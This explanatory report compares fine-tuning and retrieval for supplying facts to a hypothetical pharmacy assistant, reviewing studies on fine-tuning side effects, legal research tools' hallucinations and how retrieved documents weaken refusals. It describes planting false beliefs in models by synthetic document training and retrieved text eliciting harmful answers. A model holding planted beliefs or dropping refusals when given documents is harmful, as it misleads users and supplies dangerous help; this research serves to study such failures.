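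One example is close to the pharmacy's problem. The recommended age for routine vaccination of healthy adults against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o gave the new threshold when asked for it directly. But when the question described a healthy woman of 72, the model still applied the old threshold and recommended the vaccine on the grounds that she was over 60.

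The models also failed to learn when a fact applied. One fact was that the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. After training on it, a model gave the same figure for 8 September 2030, although it should have declined to answer.

Wu and colleagues changed only the number of epochs from the services' default settings, and the models are now old. A specialist team could probably get better results, but most customers of such a service would have trained their models in much the same way.

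### How new facts damage old ones

Learning a new fact can also make a model's other answers worse. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this on one of Google's PaLM 2 models in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) They asked the model each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were in none of the sets.

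The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. If training stopped at that peak, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all. In a run that used only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered was 96% at the early stopping point and 56% at the end.

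Across all their runs, a simple equation described test accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned from it so far. Learning a whole set of known facts would raise accuracy by about 7 points, since it gives practice in recalling what the weights already hold, while learning a whole set of unknown facts would lower it by about 8. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy by about 3 points on kinds of question that the training set did not include, so training on where places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company.

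Gekhman and colleagues proposed that a model trained on many unknown facts learns to produce answers without support, because SFT raises the probability of the example answer whether or not anything in the weights supports it. Consistent with this, when they replaced the example answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", extended training no longer reduced accuracy. The model answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and 62% of its answers were correct.

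Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for a different mechanism in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained models on invented places, some with realistic names and others with random codes. Only the realistic names did much harm, whereas a habit of unsupported answering should have made both kinds similarly harmful. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. This is probably because a model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing the weights to store a fact about one also changes what the model produces for others. This is worrying for a pharmacy, because many drug names are very similar.

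The forgetting is at least partly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on new facts with a penalty for drifting from the copy's probabilities, much like the penalty in RLHF. Loss of old facts fell from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. To do this, an operator needs control over the training loss, which the services in *FineTuneBench* did not offer.

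Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the basic finding on Qwen and Llama models. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other controlled studies that found it in longer replies too.

### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, including that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Given a description like this, the model produced the correct name 97% of the time, but given the name, it produced the correct description only 0.1% of the time. If the sentence is in the prompt, a capable model can easily answer both kinds of question.

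One possible reason is that the training loss raises the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" after text about the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, but nothing in it raises the probability of the title after the name. Adding paraphrases doesn't help if they all keep the description and the name in the same order. Berglund and colleagues included 30 paraphrases of each fact, and the models still failed the reverse questions.

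Leaflets nearly always go from the medicine to its warnings, but a customer may well ask the reverse, such as which medicines to avoid with grapefruit juice. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. A simpler approach for an operator is to have another model write new texts that state each fact in both directions.

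### Rewriting documents hundreds of times

The best evidence in favour of training comes from applying this idea on a much larger scale. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Training Llama 3 8B directly on these texts made it slightly worse at answering questions about them. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but the gains soon slowed.

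So they used a more varied method, called EntiGraph. GPT-4 Turbo first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It then takes them two or three at a time and writes a new text about how they relate, with the original document in its prompt to limit invention. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on them, the model's accuracy without the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieval with the untrained model reached 60.4%, so training gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did.

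It may seem odd that rewriting helps, when it adds no new information. Yang, Band and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of learning in which a language model memorises only the links it has seen stated. If a document links A to B in one place and B to C in another, the model misses the link from A to C until some new text spells it out. The share of links learned after $t$ new texts is then roughly

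$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

where $p$ is the share stated in the original documents and $C$ limits how much rewriting can add, because some links do not follow from the documents at all. The remaining links fall into groups: $\mu(k)$ is the share in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one new text covers a given link in that group. Easy links come quickly and rare ones take a very long time. In the experiments, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the quantity of text doubled, so each further point cost more than the last.

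EntiGraph works on one document at a time. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) found that EntiGraph's gains level off early on questions that span several documents, and that building texts from links between documents worked better. This matters for a pharmacy, where a question about two medicines may involve two leaflets.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) outperformed retrieval by training models on up to 700 million tokens of rewritten documents mixed with machine-written questions and explained answers. Their explanation is that the documents mainly supply facts and the questions mainly teach the model to recall them. The table gives the results for Llama models with 8 billion weights.

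| Test | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and stories, Yang, Band and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| Articles and stories, Han and colleagues | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Clinical documents, Han and colleagues | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Financial documents, Han and colleagues | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |

Han and colleagues repeated the three tests with a Qwen model, and the trained model scored lower than retrieval only on the financial documents. Combining training with retrieval gave the best score in every test. But Ovadia and colleagues had found that, for recent events, retrieval worked better with the original model than with a trained one. The results probably differ because Ovadia and colleagues' training had taught the models little and may have damaged other abilities.

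Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run, including writing the synthetic text, would take 18.5 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. That figure assumes the chip runs at its full rated speed without overhead, so a real run would take considerably longer, but a pharmacy chain could still afford it. They also estimate that smaller models need more text to match retrieval, about 100 times the original quantity for a model with 14 billion weights and about 800 times for one with 1.7 billion.

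Training methods may also get simpler. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a few carefully written prompts and a lot of rewriting to outperform several elaborate methods. *KItCAT* (2026) reports that a model learned more from the original documents when the input text was corrupted during training (a score of 26.8) than from ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text (22.4).

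A tie with retrieval on an 8-billion-weight model is a modest result, however, because retrieval can do better with a stronger model. GPT-4 scored 86% when Yang, Band and colleagues gave it the right article along with each question. This kind of training requires access to the weights, but an operator can use retrieval with the strongest model on the market, even if its weights are private. Most of these tests were also multiple choice, which is easier than writing out a correct dose unprompted.

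### How firmly a trained fact holds

A model that recalls a fact in a test may not use it elsewhere, as the vaccine example showed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Believe It or Not* by planting false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the usual 350. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook passages and other texts that assumed the fact was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried asserting the same facts in a system prompt and, separately, editing the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit.

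AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The prompted model and the one trained on documents both used the false fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But when a second model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it. The model trained on documents usually kept defending it, even when told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false.

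Plausibility made a large difference. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate planted facts from true ones. The probes detected most planted facts but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended.

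Document training can instil a fact much more deeply than question-and-answer pairs did in *FineTuneBench*, and Anthropic has found that documents also teach a model its constitution (a statement of how it should behave) better than example chats do. Facts in a prompt are easier to dislodge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists, which worked better than prompting alone but still did not withstand repeated push-back. All these facts were false, and a true leaflet should be easier to defend, but a customer who insists on a higher dose applies much the same pressure as that push-back.

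### When the leaflet changes

Suppose the pharmacy has used the best of these methods to train a model on its leaflets, and the model recalls them perfectly. Then the manufacturer of a painkiller cuts the maximum dose from eight tablets a day to six.

With retrieval, the chain only has to replace one document. Retrieval systems still make errors, as legal research tools show, but the old figure is no longer in the store. With training, hundreds of synthetic texts are based on the old figure, and some never state it. For example, one might give a pack of 32 tablets as a four-day supply at the full dose. The chain would have to find and rewrite all of these texts, then either train again from the original weights or train the new dose over the old one. With thousands of leaflets, some revision is nearly always due, so repeating the whole run each time is impractical. That leaves training over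 the old dose, which is the kind of update that the models in *FineTuneBench* handled worst. The assistant might then correctly give the maximum as six, but tell a customer who has taken six that two more would be fine. Slocum and colleagues reliably overrode plausible facts, but they used 40,000 documents for each one.

Deleting facts is even harder. If a manufacturer withdraws a medicine, further training may stop a model from mentioning it, but it is difficult to prove that the information has gone from the weights. The sure way to remove the information is to repeat the whole training without the medicine's leaflet.

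The chain's staff might also need information that customers should not see, such as supplier prices or the procedure for controlled drugs. Search software can check a user's permissions before any passage reaches the prompt. Facts trained into the weights can't be restricted this way, because every user of a model gets the same weights. A system prompt can instruct the model to keep staff information from customers, but a persistent customer may get it anyway. The chain could train separate models for staff and the public, but this would not work in a company where every employee has access to a different set of files.

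Citations are also less reliable without retrieval. Han and colleagues included each document's title in the training text, and accuracy in early trials was lower without it, so a trained model may well be able to name the right leaflet. But its citation wouldn't prove where the dose came from, and the model could easily attach this year's date to last year's figure. A pharmacist would have to open the leaflet to check.

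## Supplying facts that can be cited: legal research tools

Lawyers need much the same from a research assistant as the pharmacy needs from its leaflets. The law changes, and lawyers have to cite a source for each statement they make about it, which a colleague or judge can check. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023, both began selling assistants that search their databases and write answers with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

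### The Stanford study

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested those claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not choose questions to suit a result. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from a course for the bar exam. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. For example, one asked for a case showing that prosecutors can charge a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

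Between March and May 2024, the researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. They also ran the questions on GPT-4 without retrieval and told it to cite cases and avoid hedging.

Graders with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on 85% of them. The researchers also identified likely causes of the hallucinated answers, sometimes several for one answer.

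| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | more than 1 in 6 |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
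| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but partly because the tools gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about 44% and Lexis+ AI in about 21%. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The instruction to avoid hedging may also have made GPT-4 look worse.

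The researchers chose hard questions on purpose, so these rates do not estimate how often the tools went wrong in everyday use.

### Newer products and newer tests

The Stanford figures are also out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel Legal, released that August. Both companies disputed the findings. Newer tests cover different products or different kinds of question, and their results vary widely.

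Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the most favourable. In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions from US law firms to three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. On a combined score, all four beat lawyers working without generative AI. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate the performance of the market as a whole.

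In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) did test the two big publishers' tools, on surveys of state law. Their 1,647 yes-or-no questions asked whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contained a given provision. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis's got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped build, got 83%. These surveys are unusually hard because a tool has to find the right provision in each of 50 legal codes. In Vals AI's test, too, scores were 14 points lower on average when a question covered more than one jurisdiction.

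Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight systems that paired two search methods with four models, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. On the EU questions, with keyword search, 20% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported claim, against 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. With embedding search, the rates were 36% and 48%. On the civil code questions, GPT-5 did worse with embedding search but Llama did better, so an operator would need to test its own combination of model and search method.

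The best evidence of practical value is a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and others, summarised by LLRX, in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with different tools. Students using a retrieval tool submitted about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive.

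### When the search misses the right source

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants' mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Searches usually look for text similar to the question, but in law similar text may be irrelevant. They also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI found articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. To search for negligence law, the software would first have had to identify the legal issue.

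The usual measure of a search is its recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant items found}}{\text{relevant items that exist}}$$

Recall is hard to interpret without precision, the share of the items found that are relevant. In the test by Afane and colleagues, the relevant items were the states that had a given provision. Lexis's tool had 29% recall and 69% precision, so it missed most of those states but was usually right about the ones it listed. Westlaw's tool had 91% recall and 50% precision, largely because it answered yes so often. For a customer with an allergy, low recall would be more dangerous than low precision, because a list of medicines to avoid could leave out most of them.

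Recall is hard to measure because it requires a complete list of the correct answers. The reference list came from US Department of Labor attorneys, who spend over six months compiling it. STARA reported 181 provisions that were not on the list, and Afane and colleagues found that 135 were real, which raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the 83% figure is still the fair one to compare with those tools.

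One common remedy is reranking. The software retrieves many passages, then a second model reads each one alongside the question and reorders them. Only the best go into the prompt. STARA does something similar. It attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision, then uses a language model to judge whether the provision answers the question. But no reranker can recover a passage that an earlier step has dropped. To save computation, Afane and colleagues ran keyword filters before STARA's model read anything, and the filters sometimes removed provisions with unusual wording.

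### Outdated and conflicting sources

Legal databases keep decisions after courts have overruled them. Lexis+ AI described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned it. It also presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as valid, citing the judgment that struck it down. Both cited documents were current, but the answers repeated the old law that those documents discussed.

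A dated index helps with this problem by storing a date, jurisdiction and legal status with each passage, so that the software can exclude superseded passages and show the model the dates of the rest. The index would also need the dates between which each rule applies, because a document's date doesn't show whether every rule in it still applies. Michigan's current code, for example, still contains a benefits formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and STARA reported that formula as the state's method.

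Removing overruled cases can also backfire if the software does it too late. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the software wrote the statement first, then suppressed the citation because Westlaw had flagged the case. Without the citation, readers lost their best chance of noticing the error.

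Sources can also conflict because they carry different authority. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled a question about employees' retaliation claims, and it cited cases on both sides. But one of those cases was the most recent controlling decision, and the cases against it were older rulings from lower courts. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore check whether an authority supports a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. An operator can label each passage with its source's rank and state in the prompt which kind of source prevails.

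This problem is easier for the pharmacy, because it can replace an old leaflet. But a manufacturer's leaflet may conflict with a national prescribing guideline, and someone at the chain has to decide in advance which takes precedence.

### When the answer comes from the weights

Another answer from Ask Practical Law AI said that courts assess abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles cited in the answer discussed the reversal, and one mentioned it in the title. The model's training data probably contained far more text from the decades when the old standard applied. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model's training may outweigh the retrieved text in such cases, but they could not confirm this because the products list the retrieved documents without showing exactly which passages reached the model.

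Retrieval gives a model evidence, but the model may not use it if training has made another answer more likely. Models often do follow the documents, as Lewis and colleagues' system did when they gave it an index from the wrong year. A retrieved passage is probably less likely to override a legal rule that appears in thousands of training documents. An operator can measure this by changing a fact in a test document and counting how often the answer changes to match. The pharmacy could do this by putting a false dose in a copy of a leaflet and keeping the test away from customers.

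A model may also answer from its weights when a search finds nothing. In Vals AI's test, ChatGPT would report that it could not find a particular judgment or law and then answer from its own knowledge, sometimes earning partial marks. An operator can instead instruct the model to answer "not found" unless a passage contains the answer, but models are not very good at this.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested language models on 5,314 questions. Each showed an excerpt from a court opinion that cited an earlier case and asked which of several listed rulings that case stood for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may do better.

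Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a ruling in 30% of the 1,670 questions, but it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct ruling. For the pharmacy, such caution would send some customers to a pharmacist unnecessarily, a much smaller harm than giving a wrong dose.

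Developers can train a model to make better use of retrieved passages. Retrieved text can also change which requests a model refuses.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that an answer has misdescribed it. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral behind a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with the Westlaw and Lexis assistants, and gave the example of a question about temporary insanity in Missouri.

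Newer products have not eliminated the problem. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from the case and denied payment for the appeal over two briefs drafted with CoCounsel. The briefs cited real authorities but attributed three quotations to them that they do not contain. They also said that the court had reversed an increased sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld it. A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Many of these probably involved general chatbots without a legal database.

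To measure citation support, evaluators split an answer into separate factual claims, compare each with the passage cited for it, and report the share that the passages support. Das and colleagues applied a similar method to retrieved evidence and also counted the answers with at least one unsupported claim. The two figures can look very different. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the EU questions, only 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but 20% of answers contained one, because the average answer made about 18 claims. If each claim has the same independent chance $c$ of being unsupported, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one is

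$$1-(1-c)^n$$

These numbers give a risk of 24%, close to the observed 20%. An answer with four claims would have a risk of only 6%. Length may partly explain why Westlaw's tool did badly in the Stanford study, since its answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI averaged 219. The lower risk of short answers is also a good reason for the pharmacy to keep its replies short.

As a safeguard, a second model can make the same comparison, checking each claim against its passage before the user sees the answer. Demir found that accepting a language model's choice only when a decision model agreed cut wrong citations by half. Disagreements went to a person for review. The checking model also makes mistakes, and a claim can match its passage even when the passage is out of date.

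Checking quotations is easier and needs no model, since ordinary software can search the source for the exact words. Such a search would have caught the three false quotations in *Farris*. The pharmacy could block any reply whose quotation does not match the leaflet. It would still need a separate check that the direct reply agrees with the quotation.

### Long prompts and repeated searching

By 2026, operators had two alternatives to searching once and answering from a few short passages.

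Models now accept much longer prompts, so an operator can reduce the risk of omitting a relevant condition by supplying whole documents instead of excerpts. Magesh and colleagues describe a possible example of this problem, in which Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline by citing a case about tax court deadlines. The excerpt may have lacked the key information, or the model may have ignored it. The pharmacy could sensibly use search to choose a leaflet and then put the whole leaflet in the prompt.

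The other option is to use an agent, a model that can run searches itself. The model writes a query, reads the results, and either answers or searches again. For example, it might find a case and then search for later decisions that overruled it. Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel Legal as such an agent. Alexander (2026), a vice-president at Thomson Reuters, reports the company's own evaluation in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*. The evaluation used 50 tasks estimated to take a lawyer six hours each on average. CoCounsel Legal finished each in under eight minutes, and attorneys judged its work better than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The article gives no rate for unsupported citations, so it does not show how far agents have solved that problem. Alexander also warns that an early mistake can carry through the research and drafting that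 follow.

More searching seems to improve accuracy, at least on surveys. On a set of 24 questions, Lexis's tool scored 66% when it surveyed all the states at once and 83% when Afane and colleagues limited it to three states at a time. STARA, the most accurate tool in their test, took about 3.3 hours to survey all 50 states on a single question, or 50 minutes when it ran four tasks at once. That is much faster than the months of work attorneys would need, but much too slow for a chat. Most of the pharmacy's questions concern a single medicine, so one search should be enough. If a customer asks about taking two medicines together, the assistant should search for each one and read both leaflets before answering.

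## How retrieved documents change a model's refusals: the Bloomberg and Ottawa studies

Many models that decline a harmful request stop declining it when software adds a few paragraphs of Wikipedia to the prompt, even though retrieval leaves the weights changed by safety training as they were. The legal tools' errors were failures of accuracy, but here even an accurate answer can be one the model should not have given.

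A team at Bloomberg measured this effect on a large scale in 2025, and two researchers at the University of Ottawa tried to isolate its causes in 2026. Both teams found that testing a model without documents does not show how safely it will behave with them. They differ on how much harmless documents contribute to the effect, which matters to an operator like the pharmacy, whose documents are all trustworthy.

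### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, covering 16 categories of risk such as malware, fraud and physical harm. Each model answered every question twice, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a keyword search and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

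Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without documents and 9.2% (more than 500) with them. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with documents. The table shows seven of the eleven, with the answers split by whether the retrieved paragraphs were safe. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of paragraph set occurred.

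| Unsafe answers | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

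Zephyr was already so unsafe that documents made little difference. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, it declined 22% of the time and got only 43% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on that test, 78%, and documents barely changed its results on the harmful questions, so a model can evidently use documents well without losing its refusals.

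An and colleagues counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if any of them contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets did. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers is therefore

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% \approx 9.2\%$$

Safe documents account for 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, so about 82% of the unsafe answers came with safe documents. An unsafe set was four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe sets were 18 times as common. Removing unsafe documents from the store would therefore achieve little. If an operator replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, and the model then failed at the usual rate for safe sets, unsafe answers would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

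The calculation depends on correct safety labels. Llama Guard 2 flagged too many safe documents as unsafe, so the researchers counted a paragraph as unsafe only if Llama 3 70B also flagged it. They checked a sample by hand and were satisfied with the labels. But requiring both models to agree will miss some unsafe paragraphs, so a few of the "safe" sets may have contained part of an answer.

### Why a harmless paragraph might matter

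An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers models gave when the documents were safe, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. One model, for example, drew on a paragraph about police using GPS trackers to follow fleeing cars when giving advice on evading the police. In other cases the model added harmful material from its weights, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

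Their explanation is explicitly a conjecture. Developers mostly teach models to refuse using questions without documents attached. A RAG prompt asks for a summary of the supplied sources, so it may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model was trained on. Relevant paragraphs may also make the request resemble the ordinary research questions the model was trained to answer. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it has learned. One paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

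If this is right, the models learned to refuse in the kind of conversation used for their safety training but refuse less reliably in another kind. The weakness does not seem limited to SFT. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that retrieval lowered refusal rates in five models trained with different combinations of SFT, DPO, RLHF and other methods.

### Separating the answer from the topic

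The Bloomberg test used whatever the search returned, so it could not fully separate the effect of a dangerous topic from the effect of finding the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, did this by choosing the documents themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and the researchers used 346 of them, covering 20 kinds of harm. Five open-weight models then answered each question under four conditions:

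- with no documents;
- with the article that contained all or part of the answer;
- with articles, usually three, on the same topic but without the answer;
- with random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds or gardens.

The table gives the share of responses that contained the specific harmful information the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Random |
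|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, but an accurate response is not always harmful. To measure harm, the researchers ran three safety classifiers and counted a response as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the accuracy figures, but documents containing the answer again produced the highest rate in every model, and random documents produced the lowest. With same-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, though still very rarely, and only Qwen became clearly less safe.

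Qwen's accuracy hardly changed with same-topic documents, presumably because the harmful material it added was often more general than the question required. In one example, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With articles on related weapons, it said they lacked the details but still gave general guidance. With random articles, it said only that they lacked the details.

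Some of the added safety from random documents came from models refusing for lack of information, which is a poor reason to refuse a harmful request. Without documents, Phi refused on ethical grounds to discuss a method of causing fatal car accidents and suggested where to find support. With articles about gardening, it replied only that the documents did not cover the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should count these two kinds of refusal separately, because a refusal for lack of information may disappear once a search finds it. In the pharmacy's case, "the leaflet does not cover that" would be the wrong reply to a customer planning to exceed a dose, even though a safety classifier would rate it safe.

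### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that documents containing a harmful answer are the most dangerous, and that a model's safety without documents predicts its safety with them fairly well but not perfectly. Gemma 7B was the exception in the Bloomberg study and Qwen in the Ottawa study. The results differ for harmless documents on the same topic, which made most of the Bloomberg models less safe but clearly affected only one Ottawa model.

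The studies probably conflict partly because their questions differ. The Ottawa questions are about particular facts in particular articles, so a model that has to rely on other articles can truthfully reply that the answer is missing. The Bloomberg questions include open requests, such as one for a speech promoting climate change denial, which almost any relevant paragraph can help with. The Ottawa test deliberately excluded such requests. It also checked more strictly that the same-topic articles did not contain the answer.

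The choice of models also seems to matter. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests, with and without web pages. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page that supported the harmful act. Even pages that argued against the act raised the average to 2.25, while with pages on unrelated subjects it was 1.72.

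Three of these models also appear in the Ottawa study, and they behaved much the same way in both. Pages arguing against the act raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 0.93 and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.17, and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 0.05. The four Qwen models in the study rose by about 0.70 on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four models, so the overall average makes the problem look more general than it is.

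Nawal and colleagues also offer the best evidence that the topic itself triggers the harmful answers. The harmful details were often absent from the retrieved pages, so they must have come from the model's weights. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words, refusals returned, although the pages still contained arguments against the act.

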